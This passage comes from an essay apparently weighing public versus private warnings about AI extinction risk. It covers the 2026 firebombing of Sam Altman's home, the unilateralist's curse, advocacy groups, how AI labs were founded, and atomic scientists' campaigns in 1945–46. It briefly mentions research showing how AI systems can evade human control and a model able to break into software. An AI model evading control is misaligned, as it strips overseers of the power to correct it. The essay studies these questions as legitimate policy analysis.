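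Distress is also a harm in itself. A campaign that frightens a million people and changes no policy has made many of them unhappy without any benefit. Studies of whether fear persuades people are a poor guide to how long that unhappiness lasts.

### Violence

On 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It set fire to an outside gate, and nobody was hurt. Police soon arrested a 20-year-old Texan at OpenAI's headquarters, according to Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). He faces state charges, including attempted murder, and federal explosives and firearms charges, and has pleaded not guilty. In July his lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI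 CEO's SF home* (2026).

Most of what is publicly known about the motive comes from the prosecution. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) alleges that he carried a document calling for the killing of AI executives and admitting an attempt to kill Altman. According to the federal complaint, the document also referred to "our impending extinction". *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026) recounts that before the attack he told the makers of a podcast that AI would probably end the human race. This evidence suggests that he feared extinction, but it doesn't establish how much that fear contributed to the attack, compared with his mental illness, or whose warnings he had in mind.

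PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, condemned the attack. In its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), PauseAI said the suspect had posted 34 messages on its public chat server over about two years but had no role in the group. Goldman reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) that Stop AI, a separate protest group, also condemned the violence and said the suspect had never been a member.

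Within days, several people blamed the warnings for the attack. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reports that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, told "doomers" to look at "what they have helped incite". Lehane said that spreading such ideas has consequences. The writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of AI alarmism, read the accused man's posts and concluded that talk of existential risk had radicalised him over a long period. Altman at first linked the attack to a critical article about him in The New Yorker, but The Verge reports that he later took back some of what he had said about it.

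Others pointed out that AI executives, including Altman, had themselves warned of disaster. Wright had no more evidence about the attacker's thinking than Krishnan did, but thought it just as plausible that the man was reacting to wealthy people who seemed to be blocking regulation. Wright's example was OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who donated $50 million to a political group that opposes many AI rules.

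Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University, argues that people who believe the end is near become more willing to take risks and support extreme acts. The Islamic State used apocalyptic ideas to justify its brutality, and Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", justified nearly 20 years of bombings by the disaster he expected from technology. These cases make the argument plausible, but far more people hold such beliefs and never hurt anyone.

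PauseAI argues that organised, peaceful movements make violence less likely because they give frightened people something lawful to do and someone to urge restraint. The group's moderators had warned the suspect about an ambiguous message. If he is guilty, the warning didn't stop him, but he had not taken part in the group's campaigns, the lawful activity that PauseAI expects to reduce violence.

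People have also turned to violence over AI without any apparent fear of extinction. Days before the attack on Altman's home, somebody fired 13 shots into the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre, and left a note that read "No data centers". Still, a larger audience is more likely to include somebody dangerous, while a briefing for 150 legislators carries almost no risk of this kind. The risk from one more campaign depends on how many people have already heard the message, which by 2026 they could hear from books, a documentary and the heads of the AI companies.

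### When one person can decide for everyone

Even if these dangers justify silence for a time, silence requires everyone who knows about the risk to cooperate. Suppose 20 people know of a danger that they ought to keep quiet about. They all mean well, but each independently has a 5 per cent chance of misjudging the matter and publishing. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

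or about 64 per cent. With 50 people it is 92 per cent.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this is a general problem. When several well-meaning people can each take a step alone, and each relies on their own judgment, someone will take it more often than is best. The person who acts is likely to be the one who most overestimated the benefits. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with the similar "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winning bidder may have overpaid, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

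The 64 per cent figure depends on the 20 people making their mistakes independently. But they may read the same papers and talk to each other, so they will often be wrong together. If they always made their mistakes together, the chance of a wrongful publication would be only 5 per cent. The figure for a real group probably lies between the two.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which would discourage people from acting alone. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Unilateralist's curse* suggests that a group could decide together, discuss the question before anyone acts, or adopt a norm of deferring to other members. In the example, requiring one other person to independently reach the same view before anyone publishes would cut the chance of a wrongful publication from 64 to 26 per cent. Requiring two others would cut it to about 8 per cent.

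But requiring everyone's consent creates the opposite problem. If a warning ought to go out and each of the 20 has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly vetoing it, there is a 64 per cent chance that somebody will block it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that acting without society's consent usually does more good than harm. For example, an engineer who finds that an AI company is hiding a danger shouldn't have to get consent from colleagues whose shares would lose value.

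Consulting others makes most sense before anybody has published, because a group that waits can still speak later, while nobody can make the public forget a warning. Waiting a month does little harm unless the danger is close. A laboratory might keep a newly discovered weakness quiet, at least until it has told the people who can fix it. But the general warning about AI and extinction is already public, and a careful researcher can't undo that by staying silent. Their silence only gives people who are less careful about dates and probabilities a larger share of the public's attention.

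## The case for informing the public

Some people want to warn the public because they think governments will do too little otherwise. Others think people have a right to hear about a danger to their lives, even if telling them changes no policy.

### Officials who believe a warning and do nothing

Persuading an official helps only if the official then acts. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has warned about advanced AI for about two decades. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, from mid-2025, he describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to say what they really feared. The most they would say was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe out humanity, and that the process could start within three years. Members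 of Congress also praised Soares's forthcoming book privately, but none would endorse it publicly.

If legislators like these are common, they need a reason to think they can speak up without losing their seats, and another briefing won't give them one. Soares's evidence is thin, though. He can't share the details of such dinners, and some of his colleagues suspect that politicians tell their supporters what they want to hear.

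Wiblin (2026) attributes the inaction to politicians' incentives. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, written for the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, he argues that politicians fear public opinion, and above all fear being blamed for a disaster they were warned about and could have prevented. Most voters already want companies to develop AI more carefully, but they don't yet care enough to make politicians afraid. If AI risk became one of the country's top two or three priorities, Wiblin thinks the US government could stop a race to superintelligence with little difficulty. Only a few thousand people have the expertise to pursue it, and the machines they need come from a handful of factories and sit in huge buildings at known locations.

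Ministers have little reason to fear blame for ignoring a private warning. If disaster follows, voters may never hear about a confidential briefing, but an opponent can quote a newspaper article at the next election. However, fear of blame only motivates ministers to prevent disasters that voters would survive. It can also discourage action, because a minister who passes a costly law may look foolish if no disaster follows. Public concern makes that mistake easier to forgive, which may matter as much as the threat of punishment for doing nothing.

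### Lobbying

AI companies give officials reasons not to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology founder who is new to AI safety, counts 3,570 registered federal AI lobbyists in the United States. In Britain, AI companies and their allies held more than 530 ministerial-level meetings and outnumbered every other voice by 8.7 to 1. Campaigners can't match this lobbying, but the essay argues that they don't have to, because lobbying works best on technical questions that few voters follow, and a donation is worth less to a politician whose constituents are angry about the issue.

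California's privacy law is the essay's clearest example. Unease about data collection had grown for years, and it intensified after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained millions of Facebook users' data. Campaigners proposed a strict law by ballot initiative, and legislators passed their own version within a week to keep the initiative off the ballot. Two years later voters expanded the law, and about 20 states have since copied it. Public pressure made inaction worse for the industry than a compromise, but legislators still wrote the text.

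The essay also argues that a law needs public support after it passes, because companies keep lobbying once news coverage fades. Britain's Online Safety Act has survived a repeal petition with more than half a million signatures, and ministers have since extended it, which the essay credits to public concern for children. But the people who signed the petition were also members of the public, so an engaged public doesn't always want more regulation. In the United States, years of enormous protests over gun control have produced only modest federal laws.

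Public pressure may also produce the wrong law. The essay proposes starting with harms that people can already see, such as chatbots that form relationships with children, in the hope that the resulting rules will broaden. A law on chatbots for children could give a regulator powers that it later uses on more dangerous systems, but it could also satisfy voters, who would then stop paying attention.

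Wiblin thinks the public can show officials what people really think about AI regulation, which specialists are too few to do. He believes somebody is paying for fake accounts on X that make opposition to regulation look more popular than it is, and that these probably mislead journalists and officials. He doesn't know who runs the accounts, and he is guessing that they influence officials.

### Why an inside strategy might need outsiders

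MIRI used to concentrate on technical research. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gives two reasons for making public communication and policy its top priority instead. MIRI had become more pessimistic about researchers solving the alignment problem (getting an AI to pursue what people actually want) before it was too late, and somewhat more hopeful that governments might agree to halt the most advanced AI development for a very long time. A few dozen researchers could in principle solve a technical problem without the public noticing, but a worldwide halt requires governments to defy a rich industry, so MIRI turned to the public and policymakers.

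MIRI's main audience is still policymakers and their staff, but it considers targeting them alone expensive and probably insufficient, because some can't judge the arguments themselves and turn to advisers. MIRI therefore also wants to reach those advisers, especially those with national security experience. It wants to reach the public because elected officials like to please their constituents, though it leaves protests to other groups. This position is closer to the elite-first view than it sounds, because both sides want to influence policymakers but disagree about what that takes.

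According to Future of Life Institute's *Holly Elmore*, Elmore took up protest and founded PauseAI US after a 2023 open letter called for a pause, because she saw an approach that nobody was trying. Campaigners for a pause argue that protest makes quieter work easier. They say a licensing scheme looks moderate when a crowd outside wants to stop AI development altogether, and a company may agree to outside tests of its models to calm people down. They point to the animal welfare movement, in which one group can welcome a meat company's investment in lab-grown meat while another campaigns against the same company.

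This approach depends on officials telling the groups apart. A legislator who sees everyone worried about extinction as one movement may cancel a meeting because of what a protester did. Campaigners reply that this danger was greater when the movement was tiny, and that too many people now have opinions about AI for one group to discredit the rest.

In response to Leicht's complaint that a mass movement can't revise its demands, the campaigners also say they think a movement should state what a law must achieve and leave the mechanism to legislators. "Pause" is also hard to misunderstand, whereas a company can describe almost anything as "aligning AI". Leaving the mechanism to legislators helps when the details need to change, but not when the goal does. If a pause turned out to let a less careful country take the lead, a movement named after the pause would find that hard to admit.

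Some people who had already tried to publicise the risk doubted that one bad article could do permanent damage. They pointed out that Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and many others had publicised it for years, in books, newspapers and talks with millions of views, without changing much. They concluded that a beginner's first article was unlikely to do harm, since it would convince hardly anyone, and that there was room to experiment. By the same reasoning, a first article does little good. Their argument is also less reassuring now that a single video can reach 10 million people.

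### Saying it plainly

Soares thinks many advocates have weakened their own case by understating it. He cites SB 1047, a California bill that would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised its drafters to say openly that AI could cause extinction and to ask for rules with real force. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, but the governor vetoed it. One person who helped draft it concluded that a slightly milder bill might have become law.

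Soares concluded the opposite. Senator Ted Cruz had warned that regulation would put the United States behind China, and J.D. Vance had warned that it would protect established companies from competition. Soares took these remarks as a sign that politicians saw the debate as an ordinary dispute about an ordinary industry. He thought the bill encouraged this view, because people who expect everyone to die would usually ask for much stronger measures than an annual report.

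He admits that the defeat fits both explanations. He puts more weight on the reception of his very blunt book. He and his co-author approached about seven national security professionals, and five praised it strongly. But most elected officials declined to comment, as did most people who work in AI, and praising a book is far easier than voting for a law. The advice also applies equally well in private meetings and on television, so it supports a public campaign only if officials also need to hear the blunt version from voters.

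### Warnings and the founding of AI companies

Some people who heard early warnings about AI responded by building it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, was for years the best-known person warning about AI. In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to speed up artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. In the post, reproduced in Smoking Robot (2023), Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had helped the AI company DeepMind get funded and was "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman was teasing a critic, so the remark needs checking against other records.

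The records show that MIRI's circle gave Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, access to money. Hassabis spent a year trying to get invited to speak at the Singularity Summit, a conference that MIRI organised under its earlier name. *DeepMind and Google*, an article in 1843 magazine, describes the lecture as an alibi for getting a minute with the investor Peter Thiel. Thiel did invest, and Jaan Tallinn's fund joined in later rounds and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company. The records don't show that a warning gave Hassabis the idea for the company or persuaded Thiel to fund it.

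The evidence on OpenAI is better, because a lawsuit made its founders' emails public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them, and OpenAI has published some itself. On 25 May 2015 Altman told Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind the year before. In June Altman proposed a laboratory that would treat safety as "a first-class requirement", and suggested holding back a letter about regulation until the laboratory was under way. Musk agreed to all of it.

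Altman doesn't say in his May email where the worry came from. According to a comment on *OpenAI Email Archives*, he and Musk had both read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and each met Bostrom at least once in 2015. Musk had also heard DeepMind's plans firsthand. According to a passage from Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, quoted in *Book review*, DeepMind invited Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman to a meeting of its safety board, and Hassabis felt double-crossed when they later backed a rival. By February 2016, Musk was writing that DeepMind caused him "extreme mental stress".

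Further warnings didn't stop the project. In January 2016, someone whose name is redacted in the court records wrote to Musk that releasing AI openly might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied that the laboratory could share less of its science as it got closer to building AI, and Musk answered "Yup".

Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI, has the clearest link of the three because it attracted both early investors from AI safety and employees worried about catastrophe. One of those investors argues that the founders could easily have raised the money elsewhere, and that returns from such investments pay for safety research.

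Altman's reasoning depended on fear of AI, but also on the beliefs that nobody could stop it and that his own group would handle it better than Google. Anyone who accepts a warning and holds both beliefs has a reason to build the technology quickly, and many founders of technology companies probably hold both. A warning that included a believable way to stop AI might have led to a different decision.

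The history doesn't show how much sooner advanced AI arrived because of the warnings. Google and other large companies were already hiring the best researchers, and without the warnings people who cared less about safety might have led the field. The history also doesn't show that secrecy was the mistake, since *Superintelligence* was a bestseller that Altman and Musk could have read even if nobody had courted technology executives. The stronger lesson is that it matters who hears first, because investors and engineers can respond to a warning by starting a company, which voters and most legislators can only restrain. For years the people best placed to build AI took the danger more seriously than the people who could have regulated it. This is a reason not to warn builders first, but it is hardly a reason to avoid briefing legislators.

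### A right to know

A surgeon tells patients about the risks of an operation, even when almost all of them go ahead, because it is their bodies that are at risk. Some people think the public has the same claim to know about the risks of AI. According to the 2026 essay on extinction and public opinion, the oldest demand in democratic politics is that decisions binding everyone "must be made with everyone in the room".

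The comparison with surgery is imperfect because a patient can refuse an operation, but a citizen can't opt out of superintelligence that others accept. If everyone had a veto, projects such as power stations would never be built. A right to know about a shared danger therefore supports a fair chance to object and to vote, which is weaker than a right to consent. Knowing about the danger also lets people make their own plans. Someone who thinks there is a one in ten chance of disaster within 20 years might save less for retirement or change careers, whatever the government does.

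It is less obvious who owes the public this information. The company that creates a risk has the strongest duty, just as the surgeon does. A researcher who merely knows about the danger imposes no risk on anyone and may have no duty to make videos about it, but still has a duty not to mislead people who ask. MIRI reports that many people at other organisations agree with it in private but give the public a weaker version of their views. If so, they may be breaching this duty even if their strategy works.

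Respecting the public's right to know doesn't require exaggerating the danger. Where specialists disagree, people are entitled to hear about the disagreement, including the view that the danger is imaginary. The right also has limits. One campaigner who felt it was wrong to keep warnings from the public made an exception for a problem that specialists were on course to solve in a way that needed secrecy. This exception is reasonable for a software flaw that engineers will fix within days, but it would be easy to abuse over ten years.

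### *Democratising Risk*

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk criticised their own field. They argued that the study of existential risk grew out of what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines three beliefs: that there is value in humans becoming something more than human (transhumanism), that the total sum of well-being should be as large as possible (total utilitarianism), and that the effects of some choices on the far future can matter more than their effects on people alive now (strong longtermism).

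These beliefs affect what counts as a disaster. Under Bostrom's original definition, an existential catastrophe occurs if humanity never reaches technological maturity. A human race that lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without much new technology would have suffered such a catastrophe, just as if a nuclear war had killed everybody. Cremer and Kemp think most people would reject that view. They cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of views that includes utilitarianism, and a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association in which 90 per cent of respondents were men. Neither survey covered the wider public, and Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that the public should be surveyed too.

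In the published version, Cremer and Kemp (2024) also report that billionaires and millionaires fund much of the field, and that most of its researchers work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area. They fear that such a group will recommend risks that other people wouldn't accept. For example, they ask why the field so often favoured developing AI carefully over delaying or stopping it, and suspect that this was partly because people in the field wanted the technology.

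They also worry about how officials respond to frightening warnings. Governments have often used emergencies to take powers that they then kept. The threat of nuclear war led the United States to let the president alone order a nuclear attack, and to build a system of secrecy that weakened democratic control without clearly preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. An official who hears in private that everyone might die could seek similar powers. Bostrom has discussed a world in which everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones so that the authorities can stop anyone from building a weapon of mass destruction. It is hard for the public to object to such measures if it has never heard of the danger.

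Cremer and Kemp would put policy proposals to assemblies of ordinary citizens. They think that the future of humanity belongs to everybody, that diverse groups make better judgments, and that voters will block extreme measures that threaten their own lives. The first reason is a claim about rights, while the other two are predictions of better results, which a bad enough record could refute.

Cremer and Kemp anticipate the reply that these are scholars exploring ideas, with no power to impose them. They answer that the scholars seek influence and have gained it: a report by the UN secretary-general adopted the language of existential risk, and a British prime minister cited the philosopher Toby Ord. Bostrom's defenders can say that his surveillance proposal was a thought experiment, but Cremer and Kemp point out that he published it in a policy journal with a list of policy implications and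 presented it in a TED talk.

Another reply weakens their case more, at least on AI. Almost every moral view condemns killing everyone, so a person can warn about extinction without any interest in transhumanism or the far future. Cremer and Kemp accept this and want researchers to study extinction separately from the question of which futures are best. Their charge of elitism then applies less to the warning than to the choice of remedy, where it still has some force. For example, MIRI wants a worldwide halt but adds in a footnote that never building smarter-than-human AI would be tragic, while many voters might be content never to build it.

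Their claim that diversity beats individual ability is also open to dispute. It rests partly on a mathematical result by Lu Hong and Scott Page, and the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that the mathematics doesn't support the conclusion people draw from it. Even if diverse groups do reason better, a citizens' assembly is very different from a mass campaign. A hundred or so people hear from experts over several weekends and can ask questions, so an assembly scores well on all four of Vaughan's tests of fidelity. Someone who distrusts viral videos could support one. But an assembly leaves everyone else uninformed, so it can't satisfy a right that each person holds.

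A commitment to democratic judgment also means accepting what voters decide. Voters who understand the danger might choose faster AI development because they want better medicine or fear China. Campaigners who invoke the public's right to decide can argue against that choice, but they can't then claim that the decision belonged to experts.

### Dangerous technical detail

If people have a right to know about a risk, it is so that they can judge the danger, object to it and plan around it. That purpose suggests the right doesn't cover everything, such as how to make a lethal virus. People need to know that somebody could make one, roughly how likely an attack is, who is doing the relevant research and what the government proposes. Instructions for making the virus would help very few of them judge these things. Publishing the instructions would also expose everyone to a new risk without their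 agreement, which the right is meant to prevent.

Anthropic's treatment of its Mythos model roughly follows this line. The public learned that the model could break into widely used software. People didn't need a list of the software's weaknesses to argue about whether any company should build such a model.

Some details are harder to classify because they are also evidence. A sceptic may reasonably refuse to believe that a laboratory can make a virus more contagious until somebody explains how. One answer is to let independent specialists inspect the details and report whether the claim is true. The public must then trust those specialists, and if the laboratory chose them, people have little more to rely on than the laboratory's own word.

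The exception for dangerous technical detail is also easy to stretch. A company could use it to withhold a long report on an embarrassing accident when only one paragraph is dangerous. The nuclear secrecy that Cremer and Kemp describe began with real weapons secrets and spread much further. A narrower rule would allow withholding only information that materially helps someone cause the harm, and would require disclosing that something was withheld and letting an outsider check the reason. The existence of a risk would almost never qualify, except when the risk is a newly discovered weakness that somebody can quickly fix.

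### The turn to the public, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Others in the field had advised against any such call. YouGov soon found that between 58 and 61 per cent of American adults supported a pause, depending on the wording. When the research group Rethink Priorities repeated the poll, it found 51 per cent support. Campaigners still cite these figures as evidence that insiders had misjudged the public.

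A one-sentence statement in May called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It did not ask for any particular law, which probably made it easier for the heads of the leading AI companies to sign. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went much further, with a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. This statement made public support part of the demand, as the argument from rights would require. The institute counts AI researchers, faith leaders, national security staff and actors among the supporters.

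MIRI also turned to the public in 2023, with a TED talk and an article in Time magazine calling for a complete shutdown. When Duleba set out its plans in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, MIRI was already considering a short book for general readers. Yudkowsky and Soares published it in September 2025 as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares said that private meetings with elected officials in Washington had gone better than he expected, which convinced him the time was right. He hoped a successful book would let politicians say in public what some already told him over dinner.

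Organisations then began paying video creators. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic in 2022 and set up Palisade Research to show policymakers how AI can evade human control. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that after a couple of years there was plenty of such research but too few people to explain it. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute started a digital media programme, which had funded 30 projects by April 2026 and planned to spend $100,000 a month. A separate eight-week fellowship in Berkeley required experienced creators to devote 60 per cent of their output to AI's effects on society. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, said there was a "massive awareness gap with the public" and that people now get much of their information from creators.

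Paying to reach an audience doesn't guarantee agreement, even from the presenter. ControlAI sponsored an episode of Hank Green's science programme SciShow that drew 1.8 million views, but Green leans towards thinking it "silly" to expect AI to kill everyone. Merve Hickok, who runs a non-profit focused on AI fairness and accountability, complained that money pouring into opposing camps had polarised the field and drawn attention away from civil rights. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, worried that many people in AI safety were too close to the companies to propose anything that would seriously hurt them. Groups that depend on viewers and small donors would have less reason to hold back, although most of this work still relies on rich donors.

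The campaigns have not yet produced large crowds. In March 2026 Elmore spoke at a protest called Stop the AI Race, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. PauseAI's biggest protest, in London that February, drew about 300 people, while a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The Seismic Foundation surveyed over 10,000 people in five countries. It found that concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67 to 36 per cent in two years, even as warnings multiplied, but the survey doesn't show why.

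By November 2026 Wiblin was asking ordinary readers to help inform others. His first suggestion was that they tell friends, relatives and colleagues candidly about their fears, because people judge which opinions are reasonable by listening to someone they already trust.

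## What private and public warnings about nuclear weapons achieved

The scientists who built the atomic bomb warned officials in private in the spring and summer of 1945, when wartime secrecy ruled out a public appeal, and began to campaign in public that autumn. The private warnings didn't change how the United States used the bomb, but the public campaign helped defeat a bill and replace it with one the scientists preferred. This contrast is some evidence for informing the public, though the two efforts had different aims and the public one relied heavily on private meetings with senators.

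### The Franck Report and Szilard's petition

In June 1945 seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory wrote *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), a secret paper on the atomic bomb's consequences for the postwar world. They described themselves as a small group of citizens who knew of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware". They thought other countries might need only three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

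The Franck Report urged the government to demonstrate the bomb on a desert or a barren island, in front of representatives of other countries, before considering its use on Japan. It argued that a surprise attack would make other nations distrust any later American offer to give up such weapons. For readers who thought an international agreement to control nuclear weapons was impossible, the report argued that the United States should keep the bomb hidden for longer, because rivals would be more reluctant to join an arms race if they had to guess whether it worked. Bostrom later used the bomb to illustrate this information hazard.

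James Franck, the physicist who chaired the group, took the report to Washington on 12 June for Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. An aide falsely told him that Stimson was away, so Franck left it with an assistant, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, attached a note objecting that the group had ignored the lives that using the bomb might save, and that without its use the world would have no adequate warning of what another war would bring.

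Nobody is sure whether Stimson saw the report. According to Arms Control Wonk (2011), a nuclear policy blog, he and his advisers found its recommendations unpersuasive. The advisers certainly disagreed with them. The Interim Committee, which advised Stimson on the bomb, had already recommended on 1 June that the United States use it on Japan without warning. The committee's scientific panel then considered and rejected a demonstration. In *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*, Compton, J. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence wrote that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

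In the spring, Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's group, had taken a memorandum to James Byrnes, soon to become secretary of state, but Byrnes refused to share it with President Truman. In July, Szilard and 69 colleagues signed *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945). They argued that the United States could not justify atomic attacks until it had published detailed surrender terms and given Japan a chance to accept them.

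General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, insisted that the petition go through official channels. Szilard gave it to Compton, who passed it to Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to Groves. Groves held it until August. Stimson's assistant then filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). The military stopped people from circulating the petition at the project's site in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, because its wording implied that the United States had a usable bomb.

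Eugene Rabinowitch, who wrote most of the Franck Report, later recalled feeling "surrounded by a kind of soundproof wall". Part of the trouble was that men who disagreed with the warnings controlled whether the president received them. A private warning can't persuade a president who never receives it, so these failures are weak evidence about how leaders respond to the warnings they do receive.

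The attempt by Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, is more informative because he reached the people in charge. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) recounts that he took his fears of an arms race to Winston Churchill in May 1944 and to Franklin Roosevelt that August. Churchill was hostile. In September the two leaders agreed to keep the atomic bomb project secret and to make sure Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians.

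A private warning had worked five years earlier. In 1939 Szilard drafted a letter, which Albert Einstein signed, telling Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be possible and that Germany might be working on one. Roosevelt soon set up a committee to look into it. Szilard and Einstein were encouraging a government to get ahead of an enemy, whereas Bohr wanted two governments to confide in a rival. The leaders took the advice that served an aim they already had, one of the patterns that Haas's contributors considered. The letter also resembles the early warnings about AI, because fear of a German bomb led Szilard to help start a programme that he later tried to restrain.

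### The campaign for civilian control

After Hiroshima the scientists could speak more freely. In October 1945 Congress took up the May-Johnson bill, which would have allowed military officers to run a new atomic energy commission and set prison terms of up to ten years for breaking its secrecy rules. Congressman Andrew May, who ran the House hearings, limited them to one day, and Groves was among the main witnesses.

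Scientists at the project's laboratories debated the bill by telephone and telegram. By the end of the month, those at the four main sites had agreed to send people to Washington to meet senators three times a week, according to the science writer Garisto. The scientists also took their case to the press and founded what became the Federation of American Scientists, which had about 3,000 members at its peak, according to *Nuclear Protest Movements*. The League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and a large federation of trade unions supported them.

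TIME's *The Guilty Men* reported at the time that protests from scientists had "flooded" the House committee, and that it had begun overhauling the bill. May agreed to a second day of hearings, at which Szilard testified. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Arthur Vandenberg used a parliamentary manoeuvre to hold up the bill in the Senate. Truman withdrew his support before the end of November. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* attributes this to both the public outcry and an analysis of the bill's faults by John Snyder, one of Truman's officials.

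A Senate committee then spent weeks learning nuclear physics with the scientists' help. On 20 December its chairman, Brien McMahon, introduced a new bill that would give civilians control of atomic energy, including the weapons. Groves opposed the bill, and the military won a liaison committee. The House also voted to put a military representative on the commission, but TIME reported that the House backed down in negotiations with the Senate. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946.

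The campaigners lobbied senators in person while also appealing to the public, so nobody can say how much each effort contributed. Publicity probably helped most by getting young, politically unknown scientists heard. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence, who already advised the government, had found the May-Johnson bill acceptable. If Congress had listened only to its established advisers, the bill might well have passed.

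The conditions for these warnings were also unusually good. The destruction of two cities had shown that the danger was real, and reporters wanted to hear from the people who had built the bomb. Many legislators had their own reasons to prefer civilian control in peacetime.

Even so, the scientists got only part of what they wanted. After news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke in February 1946, Congress tightened the bill. The final Act made nearly all information about atomic weapons secret by default, allowed the death penalty for the most serious breaches, and largely ended nuclear cooperation with Britain. The National WWII Museum is therefore too generous in crediting the scientists with relaxing the restrictions on sharing nuclear knowledge. The new civilian commission then built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons. The campaign changed who was in charge of the bomb, but it is hard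 to argue that it made nuclear war much less likely.

### The failure of international control

Many of the scientists cared even more about putting atomic energy under international control. In November 1945, 515 Harvard and MIT scientists who had done war research published a plea for it, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Savants Seek International Atom Control* (1945). But in a poll the month before, only 17 per cent of Americans wanted to put bomb-making under the United Nations Security Council, and 85 per cent approved of Truman's decision to use the bomb.

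*How Einstein, Oppenheimer and Other Scientists Failed to Convince Americans* (Melillo, 2023) describes the scientists' efforts to persuade Truman and the public. Oppenheimer met Truman on 25 October 1945, and Truman said he thought the Soviets would never build a bomb. Oppenheimer was so upset that he said he had blood on his hands instead of making the case for control. Truman later said he never wanted to see him again. In February 1946, the scientists asked an advertising industry council for a national campaign.

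From late summer 1946, announcers and hosts read the scientists' messages on popular radio programmes, including Bob Hope's. One told listeners that their ignorance was "a keg of dynamite". The broadcasters urged people to read newspapers and form discussion groups, but did not tell them what to ask their government for. The scientists disagreed among themselves about what people should do, and they couldn't raise the money for a pamphlet to explain the details. Melillo thinks the campaign was the scientists' best hope of getting Truman to negotiate further, and that it failed because it frightened people without giving them anything useful to do.

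The timing makes this doubtful. The US government had proposed international control on 14 June, before the radio messages began. Its negotiator, Bernard Baruch, wanted an international authority to control the most dangerous materials and plants, with punishments that no country could veto. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning nuclear weapons first and discussing enforcement afterwards. He also refused to give up the veto, and neither side changed its position.

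The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* reports that a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that the Soviet Union wanted to pursue its own policies without outside interference. The Soviet Union was already building its own bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure of the negotiations "overdetermined", meaning it had more than one sufficient cause. A better radio campaign might have made American voters more willing to compromise, but it could hardly have changed Stalin's mind.

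The experts working inside the government got further. Oppenheimer led the consultants who designed the international authority, and within months this radical idea was official American policy, though Baruch changed the enforcement rules. The plan did not produce an agreement either, because the advisers had persuaded the American government but not the Soviet one.

### The 1963 test ban

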